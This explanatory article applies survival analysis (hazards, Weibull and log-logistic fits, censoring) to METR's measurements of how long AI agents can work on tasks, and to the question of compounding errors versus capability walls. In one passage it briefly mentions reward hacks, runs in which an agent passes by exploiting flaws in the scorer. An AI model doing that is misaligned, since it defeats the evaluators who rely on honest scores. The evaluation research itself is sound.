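# Survival analysis and frailty models for evaluating autonomous AI agents

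## What agent tests record and how failure times are described

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long people, machines or other units last before an event such as death or breakdown. It grew out of actuaries' mortality tables. Medical researchers now use it to compare treatments, and engineers, who usually call it reliability analysis, use it to plan maintenance and set warranties. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to AI agents, which fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. The cause is unclear. An agent may fail a long task because each extra step adds another chance of a fatal mistake, or because the task contains something the agent cannot do however often it tries.

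### Agents, runs and tasks timed on humans

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. For example, it can open files, run a program, read the error message and try again. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its log is the step-by-step record. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Testers therefore repeat runs and count successes.

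Most of this work is based on a benchmark built by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded it to 228, which fall into 79 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026). Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run faster, with a target of thirty times the original speed, without breaking any of its functions.

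METR gets those durations by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The resulting task length measures how much work the task is for a person and does not directly indicate how long an agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

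Many of the task lengths are rough estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Human timings are scarcest for the long tasks, and METR timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In a March 2026 research note, METR estimated that four in five individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and four in five expert estimates are within a factor of four.

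An automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. Where a task yields a graded score, METR converts it to a pass or a fail using a threshold that represents human performance. An agent usually gets about eight runs at each task, or six in METR's more recent evaluations. A run can continue until it reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the marks where needed. Nguyen and Fithian describe the resulting data as a table with one row per run, which lists the agent, the task, the attempt number, whether the run passed, and the task length.

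### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR condenses this table into a curve for each agent that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task length, t:

p(t) = σ(β(ln T₅₀ − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. The fit has two adjustable numbers, T₅₀ and β. When a task's length equals T₅₀ the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

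T_p = T₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8 the bracket is ¼, and the 80% horizon is T₅₀ × (¼)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and its predicted chance of completing an eight-hour task is 20%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1.

Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. METR computes the margin of error by resampling families, then tasks, then runs, and refitting the curve each time. The margin of error therefore reflects the chance selection of tasks in the suite, which METR regards as the largest source of uncertainty.

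The logistic curve can also give an agent a lower 50% horizon when its record improves. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The curve assigns such failures almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole slope to account for them, which raises a strong agent's 50% horizon. METR showed this effect by changing the record of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

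Kwa and colleagues estimate that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. Less than a year after o3, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate and advises against taking it literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and agents now pass most of the tasks in it. METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

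The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for agents as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

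### Survival, hazard and three curves

Survival analysts also work with falling curves of this kind, but they start from a time of failure, T, which varies from unit to unit. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit has not failed by time t (that is, T > t). It begins at 1 and never rises.

The hazard λ(t) is the rate of failure at time t among the units that have not yet failed. It can be estimated as the fraction of units working at the start of a short interval that fail during it, divided by the interval's length. Because the hazard is calculated only among survivors, it can be high even when few failures occur. For example, few people die at age 105 because few are still alive, but the hazard at that age is very high.

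Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the survival function follows from it:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

In each short interval of length Δ, a fraction λ(t)Δ of the surviving units fails, which multiplies S by 1 − λ(t)Δ. As the intervals shrink, the product of these factors approaches exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the λ(t)Δ terms. With a steady hazard of 0.1 per hour, the cumulative hazard after seven hours is 0.7, so a fraction exp(−0.7) of the units, just under half, is still working.

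Three families of curves cover most of what analysts have tried on agents.

| Curve | S(t) | Hazard λ(t) | Course of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | Constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/η)^κ) | (κ/η)(t/η)^(κ−1) | Rises if κ > 1, falls if κ < 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/α)^β) | (β/t)(1 − S(t)) | Rises and then falls if β > 1, falls throughout if β ≤ 1 |

The exponential curve suits things whose risk of failure does not change with age. A drinking glass in a busy café breaks when somebody drops it, so a glass that has lasted a year is no more likely to break tomorrow than a new one. The chance of surviving two hours is then the square of the chance of surviving one, so a 50% chance over one hour becomes 25% over two. Under the constant-hazard interpretation of METR's data, each additional minute of task length likewise carries the same risk of failure.

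The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter to the exponential. A car tyre wears down, so its hazard rises with use and its shape is above 1. The hazard of new electronic goods often falls, giving a shape below 1, because those with factory faults tend to break early. When the shape is exactly 1, the curve is the exponential. The scale η is the time by which 63% of units have failed. For agents, κ is the shape fitted to success rates on many tasks of different lengths, and k is the shape of the hazard as a single task proceeds. The two can differ widely for the same agent.

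With a log-logistic curve, the hazard can rise and then fall, as the risk of divorce does over the course of a marriage. The scale α is the median, the time by which half the units have failed. Long after the median, the hazard shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, so a few units last a very long time.

Survival curves with the same median can differ widely at very short and very long times. An exponential, a Weibull with shape 0.6 and a log-logistic with slope 1 can all have a median of one hour. At ten hours, the exponential then leaves 0.1% of units surviving, the Weibull about 6% and the log-logistic about 9%. At six minutes, the exponential is highest at 93%, followed by the log-logistic at 91% and the Weibull at 84%. Data from around the median hardly distinguish the three, but extrapolations to very long tasks or very high reliability depend heavily on which curve is chosen.

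### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimate

Observation often stops before the event has happened. For example, a patient in a five-year trial may move abroad in the third year or still be alive when the trial ends. Statisticians call such an observation censored, or more precisely right-censored, because the time of death is known only to be later than the last contact. An observation is left-censored if the event had already happened when somebody first looked, and interval-censored if it happened between two inspections.

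Discarding censored cases would bias the result, because the units that survive longest are the most likely to still be running when a study ends. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for including them, which assumes nothing about the shape of the survival curve. At each failure time, the method takes the units still under observation just before it and multiplies the running estimate of S by the fraction that survived. A censored unit counts as at risk until its observation ends, and it is not counted as a failure.

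The calculation below uses six invented runs of one long task. An observer watches each run for up to an hour and, if it goes irrecoverably wrong, records the minute at which that happens.

| Run | Last minute observed | What happened | Runs at risk | Estimate of S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Fatal mistake | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| B | 20 | Fatal mistake | 5 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| C | 25 | Server crashed (censored) | 4 | 0.67 |
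| D | 40 | Fatal mistake | 3 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| E | 50 | Fatal mistake | 2 | 0.44 × 1/2 = 0.22 |
| F | 60 | Still on course (censored) | 1 | 0.22 |

The estimated chance of getting through the hour without failing is 22%. If the analyst had counted the crashed run C as a failure, the estimate would have been one in six, or 17%. Counting it as a survivor would have given two in six, or 33%. Dropping both censored runs would leave only the four runs that failed, and an estimate of zero.

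The method is valid only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close a unit was to failing. A server crash probably meets this condition, but a token limit may not, since an agent on the wrong track can use tokens faster than one that is nearly done. After an evaluation, METR checks whether the model had a sufficient token budget, partly to avoid mistaking an interrupted run for a lack of capability.

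Human completion times can also be censored. If a programmer gives up on a task after three hours, their completion time is right-censored, because it is known only to be more than three hours. METR leaves such attempts out of its task lengths. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes among 558 human attempts at the longer tasks. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the estimated task lengths exceeded their labels, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

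### METR's curve as a survival curve

METR did not set out to do survival analysis, but its success curve is one of the three curves above. Substituting x = β(ln T₅₀ − ln t) into the logistic function turns e^(−x) into (t/T₅₀)^β, so that

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

This is the log-logistic survival function, with the 50% horizon as its median α and the slope β as its shape parameter. The slope equals the shape parameter when the model uses natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian use base-2 logarithms, so dividing their slope by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives β.

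The hazard can then be calculated from the fitted curve. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope near 0.6. The formula in the table gives a fitted hazard of 0.11 per hour for one-hour tasks and 0.025 per hour for twelve-hour tasks, with all times measured in human work. This decline comes from comparing separate tasks, not from observing an agent's risk of failure fall as it worked. Tasks also differ in how hard they are for the agent in ways their length doesn't predict, and survival analysts call this unobserved difference frailty.

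The correspondence extends to how METR fits the curve. If every run has a hidden failure point, measured on the scale of task length, then passing a two-hour task means that the failure point lies beyond two hours, which has probability S(2), and failing means that it lies before two hours, which has probability 1 − S(2). The product of these probabilities over all runs is the quantity that METR's regression maximises, apart from the weights for task families. Statisticians call such records current status data, meaning that someone inspects each unit once and notes only whether the event has already occurred. Every observation is therefore censored, with passes right-censored and failures left-censored.

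The Kaplan–Meier estimate is not useful here because it needs at least some exact failure times, and the table contains none. Its counterpart for current status data is isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting sequence of success rates that never rises as tasks get longer. METR tried this method as one alternative to the logistic curve. It does not require the analyst to choose a formula, but like the logistic fit, it cannot recover the moment of failure.

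End-of-task data of this kind omit when and how an agent failed, which the log may show. On an eight-hour task, one agent might misread the instructions in the first minute and spend the rest of the run on the wrong problem. Another might introduce a bug halfway through and build on top of it. A third might do nearly everything correctly and then reach a step it can't complete. METR's table would record all three the same way, as failures on an eight-hour task.

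## Compounding errors and capability walls

Compounding errors and capability walls are the two possible explanations for failure on long tasks, and they call for different remedies. When errors compound, the agent can do every part of the task, but its mistakes accumulate, sometimes because one mistake makes the next more likely. Such an agent needs to work more reliably. At a capability wall, the agent has zero or near-zero chance of success and needs an ability or a tool it lacks.

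### Many small risks

If a task has N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability

p^N

Even a careful agent then fails most long tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the example of p = 0.99, for which success falls below one half at 69 steps. Solving for N gives the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to s:

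N = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising the per-step success rate p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the task length an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that gains which look negligible on short tests can greatly increase the length of tasks a model completes.

The formula assumes that every step is necessary. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that METR's results may arise because a long task is a series of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The assumption does not hold when an agent can reach the same result by another route.

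A second premise is that the chance of error is the same at every step and does not depend on what happened before. If 1% of runs get every step wrong and the other 99% make no mistakes, average step accuracy is still 99%, but 99% of runs succeed however long the task is. Dependence can also increase errors. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier work, the model made more mistakes afterwards, although models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

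The formula also leaves out repair. Wang and colleagues illustrate its importance with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that already contains one has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance at each step of repairing an existing error, about six in ten survive, even though the 3% error rate is unchanged. For an agent that repairs its work, p must therefore be the chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, not the chance of avoiding any mistake. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), real success rates are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than p^N.

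### Impossible steps

If capability walls explain an agent's failures, its success probability is near one on some tasks and near zero on the others. Repeated runs of the same task end the same way, and failed runs tend to get stuck at the same point. If errors compound, some runs of a medium-length task succeed and others fail, and the fatal mistakes occur at different points.

Yet capability walls can produce the same relationship between length and success. Suppose an agent never makes random errors but finds one step in a hundred impossible, and these steps are scattered at random among the tasks. The chance that a 69-step task contains none of them is 0.99^69, or just under half. Averaged over many tasks, the success rate again follows p^N, even though no single run involves chance.

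A curve of success rate against task length does not show whether an agent fails at a different subtask each time or at the same one in every run. Ord treats a good fit to an exponential curve as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed. That may well be right, but it would be equally true for an agent that makes no random errors and fails only at subtasks it cannot do.

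### Two agents with the same score

Repeating tasks can distinguish compounding errors from capability walls when task length cannot. Suppose agent A has an independent 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while agent B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on the benchmark. If each agent attempts every task twice, B gets the same result both times, while A's two results differ on about half the tasks.

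| Outcome of two runs of the same task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 25% | 50% |
| One succeeds | 50% | 0% |
| Neither succeeds | 25% | 50% |

In general, the chance of two successes equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the success rate between tasks. Agent A has the same rate on every task, so its variance is zero and the chance is ¼. Agent B's rates are all 0 or 1, so its variance is ¼ and the chance is ½.

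Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish these agents. They propose a consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. Agent A scores 0 and agent B scores 1.

Over ten runs, agent A would solve nearly every task at least once and almost none every time, while agent B would score 50% on both measures. Real agents fall between the two. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran one agent ten times on each of a set of desktop computer tasks. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only 36% every time.

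### Gray's repeatable and transient faults

Software engineers had already faced a similar problem. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied failures at Tandem, which made computers designed to keep running when a part fails. He divided software faults into Bohrbugs, which recur on every retry, and Heisenbugs, which usually disappear when the program restarts and tries again. The names refer to Niels Bohr's solid, predictable atom and Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

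Gray tested the idea on the error logs of several dozen systems. When one copy of the program that manages print jobs detected a fault, it stopped and a second copy retried the operation. Only one of 132 faults stopped the second copy too. Gray reasoned that testing and months of use had already removed most of the bugs that cause a failure every time.

A capability wall corresponds to a Bohrbug, and a chance mistake to a Heisenbug. The proportions Gray found can't be assumed to hold for agents, because benchmark designers look for tasks that current agents fail, so nothing has filtered out the repeatable failures. The mix also varies widely between kinds of software. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) cites a count of 520 faults from 18 NASA space missions, of which 61% were Bohrbugs.

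Gray's single-retry test is also too weak for agents. Agent A fails half of its retries by chance, so half of its failures would look like Bohrbugs. Gray could rely on one retry because the second attempt nearly always worked. An agent's chance of success on a task can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and estimating it takes many runs.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a task has 60 steps. Step 40 is a capability wall, meaning the agent cannot do it, and each of the other steps carries a 1% risk of failure. About 32% of runs fail before they reach the wall and 68% fail at it, but end-of-task data show only that every run failed. If a person did step 40 for the agent, its success rate would rise from zero to 55%. If the other steps each carried a 10% risk instead, the wall would hardly matter, because fewer than 2% of runs would reach it and the same help would raise the success rate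 to only 0.2%.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute may contain a capability wall. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 100 million tokens for a 32-step simulated cyberattack. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped making progress partway through, well before its budget ran out.

An apparent capability wall sometimes disappears when the agent gets a larger token budget. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent passed one of eight runs on two tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. It passed four out of four when the experimenters doubled the limit, even though the instructions still stated the old one. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on 12 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and six models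 gained about 12 percentage points on average. Nearly doubling an already large budget on a software benchmark, however, added only 0.3 points.

An agent can run out of tokens on a task that it would also fail with a larger budget. One model in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed runs on a set of cybersecurity tasks, yet a much larger budget barely improved its results. One possible reason, offered in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), is that agents mostly use extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task needs a different one.

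Tools and software can matter as much as tokens. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) analysed a collection of FrontierMath runs in which ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. It was also the only system that could search the web. The mathematics project First Proof (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on ten research problems. The model solved seven by itself, for $36, and nine inside a more elaborate program called ProofCouncil, for $1,888. A difference of two problems could be luck, but the result fits the view that some capability walls come from the software around a model.

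When an agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the software around it is at fault. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines failures that occur only when the model does something unexpected and the software handles it badly. Developers often disagree about which of the two to fix.

Unclear instructions can make an agent fail a task it is able to do, because it follows a reasonable interpretation that the scorer does not accept. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their tasks to state the criteria for success, the average success rate of an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 58% to 68%. Benchmarks can also contain errors, and if the answer key is wrong, even a perfect solution fails every time. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*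 (2026).

The position of a capability wall also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, then gave five models $300 per problem to resolve 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero.

A statement that an agent cannot do a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, tools, instructions and budget.

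Epoch AI ran GPT-5 132 times on each of ten FrontierMath problems and never got a correct answer. This does not show that the problems were impossible for GPT-5, because any success rate up to about 2% would leave at least a 5% chance of 132 straight failures on a given problem. With only eight runs, as in METR's usual procedure, any success rate up to about 31% would leave at least a 5% chance that every run fails.

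Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model has a one in 1,024 chance of solving it and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still count this problem as within reach. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only if the model succeeds in at least two independent runs, usually out of five. By that rule, the ten-step problem would almost always be out of reach.

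Whether a small chance of success counts as a wall depends partly on the use. A success rate of one in a thousand may be enough for someone who can check answers automatically and run thousands of attempts, but it is effectively zero for someone who has only one attempt.

**An early mistake can make success almost impossible.** Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Once the agent started waiting, it had almost no chance of success, but in a new run it might have asked the right person.

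Whether a mistake is due to chance or a capability wall depends on how often fresh runs repeat it. If one in five runs makes the mistake, it is due to chance, but if they all do, the agent has a capability wall at that decision. In either case, analysts should date the failure to the point at which recovery became impossible, even though the log continues.

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how often restoring an agent's state to just before its original error would have rescued a failed run. They concluded that it would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the error lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These figures are tentative because an AI model, Claude, made the judgements by reading the logs and did not rerun the agents.

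### The range between the two

An agent's chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of getting through each step, given that it has reached that step. Very different sets of chances can have the same product. In the table, the agent has about a one in a thousand chance of completing each task.

| Steps in the task | Success rate | Success rate if a person does the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
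| 687 steps with a 99% chance each | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 steps with a 50% chance each | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| One step with a 0.1% chance, the rest certain | 0.1% | 100% |

Each task has a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. This hazard is spread evenly over hundreds of steps in the top row (pure compounding) and concentrated in a single step in the bottom row (a pure wall). The task with ten uncertain steps lies between these extremes.

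Pass/fail results from repeated runs cannot distinguish these tasks, since eight attempts at any of them would almost certainly produce eight failures. Researchers could distinguish them by checking the logs to see whether the runs went wrong at the same step or in different places, or by having a person complete the suspected step and the agent do the rest.

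## Failure rates estimated from tasks of different length

METR's pass/fail records do not show when a run went wrong, so analysts have estimated the hazard by comparing success rates on shorter and longer tasks. If success falls from 80% on ten-minute tasks to 50% on one-hour tasks, they attribute the difference to the extra 50 minutes of work. In May 2025, Toby Ord used this approach to argue that the hazard is constant. Within a year, a second analysis of METR's data suggested that the hazard falls as a run continues, and Ord changed his mind.

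### A half-life for each agent

Ord drew an exponential curve through each of METR's charts of success rate against task length for six agents. This assumes a constant hazard per minute of human work. Under that assumption, the 50% time horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance at two hours and about 6% at four.

Ord's rationale is that a long task fails if any of its subtasks fails. The subtasks can differ in length, as long as the chance of success depends only on total human time. A 60-minute task is then as risky as six 10-minute tasks together, or as a 20-minute task plus forty one-minute tasks. This would explain why an agent with an even chance of completing a day's work has a less than even chance of completing two days' work, since it must succeed on both days.

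The exponential curve fitted better than METR's log-logistic curve for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two, but he did not compare the fits formally and called for someone to do so.

A constant hazard also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. For METR's agents in general, however, the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, while a constant hazard implies a ratio of about three. METR read both horizons off a log-logistic curve, so comparing them is not a clean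 test of whether the hazard is constant.

The human results fit an exponential less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would have left about 6% succeeding at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. Alternatively, the curve may combine people of different ability, since an average of exponential curves with different hazards has a longer tail than a single exponential. In a footnote, he pointed out that differences between tasks could have the same effect. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the hazard estimated from all of them will appear to decline, even if it is constant within every task.

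A reply to Ord, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, derives METR's log-logistic curve from a different mechanism, in which the hardest subtask decides the outcome. Draw one random number for each of a task's n subtasks, to represent its difficulty, and m random numbers for the agent, where a larger m means a more capable agent. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest number. Since the highest of all the numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, the chance of success is

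m / (m + n)

If n is proportional to task length, this is the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. The slopes fitted to 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, reasonably close to the predicted 1, while the human slope was 0.56.

This mechanism resembles a capability wall more than compounding errors. Its fitted hazard, 1/(T₅₀ + t), falls from the start, even though the model has no sequence of steps over which an agent could become safer. In the discussion below the post, Ord called the constant hazard a null hypothesis that he expected a better model to beat eventually.

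### Weibull curves and a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton replaced the exponential curve with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter κ lets the hazard rise or fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his assumption of a constant hazard was probably wrong.

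A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential, because the exponential is the special case κ = 1. Ord was instead convinced by the finding that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The models attempted largely the same tasks, which weakens this evidence, because any feature of those tasks that lowers κ for one model would probably lower it for the others.

Better models did not have noticeably different values of κ. Progress came almost entirely from changes in the curve's other parameter, the scale, which lower the hazard by the same factor at every task length. If the curve is exponential, dividing the hazard by some factor lengthens every horizon by that same factor. Ord had argued earlier that this holds for a curve of any shape, but it does not hold for a Weibull. With κ = 0.6, halving the hazard makes every horizon about 3.2 times longer, and doubling the horizons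 requires the hazard to fall by only 34%.

Among agents with the same 50% horizon, those with a lower κ do worse on tasks shorter than the horizon and better on longer ones. With a 50% horizon of one hour, the human κ of 0.37 gives a success rate of 86% on one-minute tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks, while a κ of 0.6 gives 94% and 9%. Ord sees an important difference between humans and agents in κ, although his earlier point about averaging over people of different ability also applies to the human value.

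Estimates for individual models are noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ close to the human value because its 50% horizon was outstanding but its 80% horizon was only average, which is typical of a shallow curve. Its κ was instead similar to that of other agents. Ord could not explain this and suspected there was too little data.

### How much the choice of curve matters

Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted only slightly better than the Weibull. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Barry tried the Weibull and ten other alternatives to the standard logistic fit. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, even on the easiest tasks. Others had thicker tails, gave less weight to surprising results, or assumed no particular formula.

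For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable alternatives, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. The estimates for most other models varied less because those models were further from the limit of METR's task suite.

The choice of tasks had at least as large an effect. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public optimisation problems. Small errors in the fitting procedure can matter too. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty on steep slopes, and removing it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

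Barry compared how well the curves predict by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting each curve to the model's other results and using it to predict success on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best on both of Barry's error measures. The Weibull curve did about as well as most of the other logistic versions. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and that a flexible curve shared by all models did even better.

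If estimating a separate slope for each model makes predictions worse, much of the apparent variation in slope is probably noise. The same is probably true of variation in κ, which also describes how steeply success declines. A common slope might mean that all the models fail in a similar way, or it might come from the task suite they share.

### Extrapolating to 99% reliability

For a Weibull curve, the ratio of the horizon at success rate p to the 50% horizon is

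T_p / T₅₀ = (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ)

The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon with a constant hazard (κ = 1) and about 1/1,160 of it with κ = 0.6. The table shows three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The log-logistic curve has a slope of 0.83, which makes it as steep at the 50% point as the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
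|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 hours | 89 hours | 168 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 16 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 51 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds | 3 min |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 0.8 seconds | 11 seconds |

In the table, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a fifth as long as the log-logistic's. Ord reports that it is only about a twentieth as long when the curves are fitted to METR's data. The gap therefore depends on how the two curves line up near the middle, as well as on their formulas. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards the 99% horizon as very uncertain under either curve.

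The choice also affects forecasts. If horizons at every success rate double every seven months, as Ord assumed in 2025, then under a constant hazard the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 43 months after the 50% horizon does. With κ = 0.6, the delay is about 71 months.

METR's data cannot settle the matter. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 in the whole suite. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks contain errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

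The number of tasks needed to choose between the curves depends on the task length at which they are compared. For ten-minute tasks, the Weibull and log-logistic curves in the table predict failure rates of 5.2% and 2.8%. With about 450 independent tasks of that length, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the rest of each curve was already known. When the failure rate is around one in 10,000, running 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would produce only one or two failures on average.

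### Errors in the human times

Errors in task length make the curve shallower. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours. It will probably pass a task labelled as eight hours that really takes a person two, and fail a task labelled as one hour that really takes eight. Both errors make success appear to depend less on length, which lowers the fitted β and κ. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests that this is why most of its fitted slopes were somewhat below 1.

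The longest task-length estimates are also the most likely to be too high, because an overestimate helps put a task at the top of the range. This tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. When Barry capped task lengths at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

Barry also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which estimates the effect of errors by adding more of them. Barry multiplied the task lengths by random factors, refitted the curve and repeated this 200 times for each level of added error. This showed how the horizon changed as the errors grew. Extending that trend backwards gives an estimate of the horizon with no error in the task lengths. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gives the following results, with the change from the unadjusted estimate in brackets.

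| Curve | Adjusted 50% horizon | Adjusted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) |
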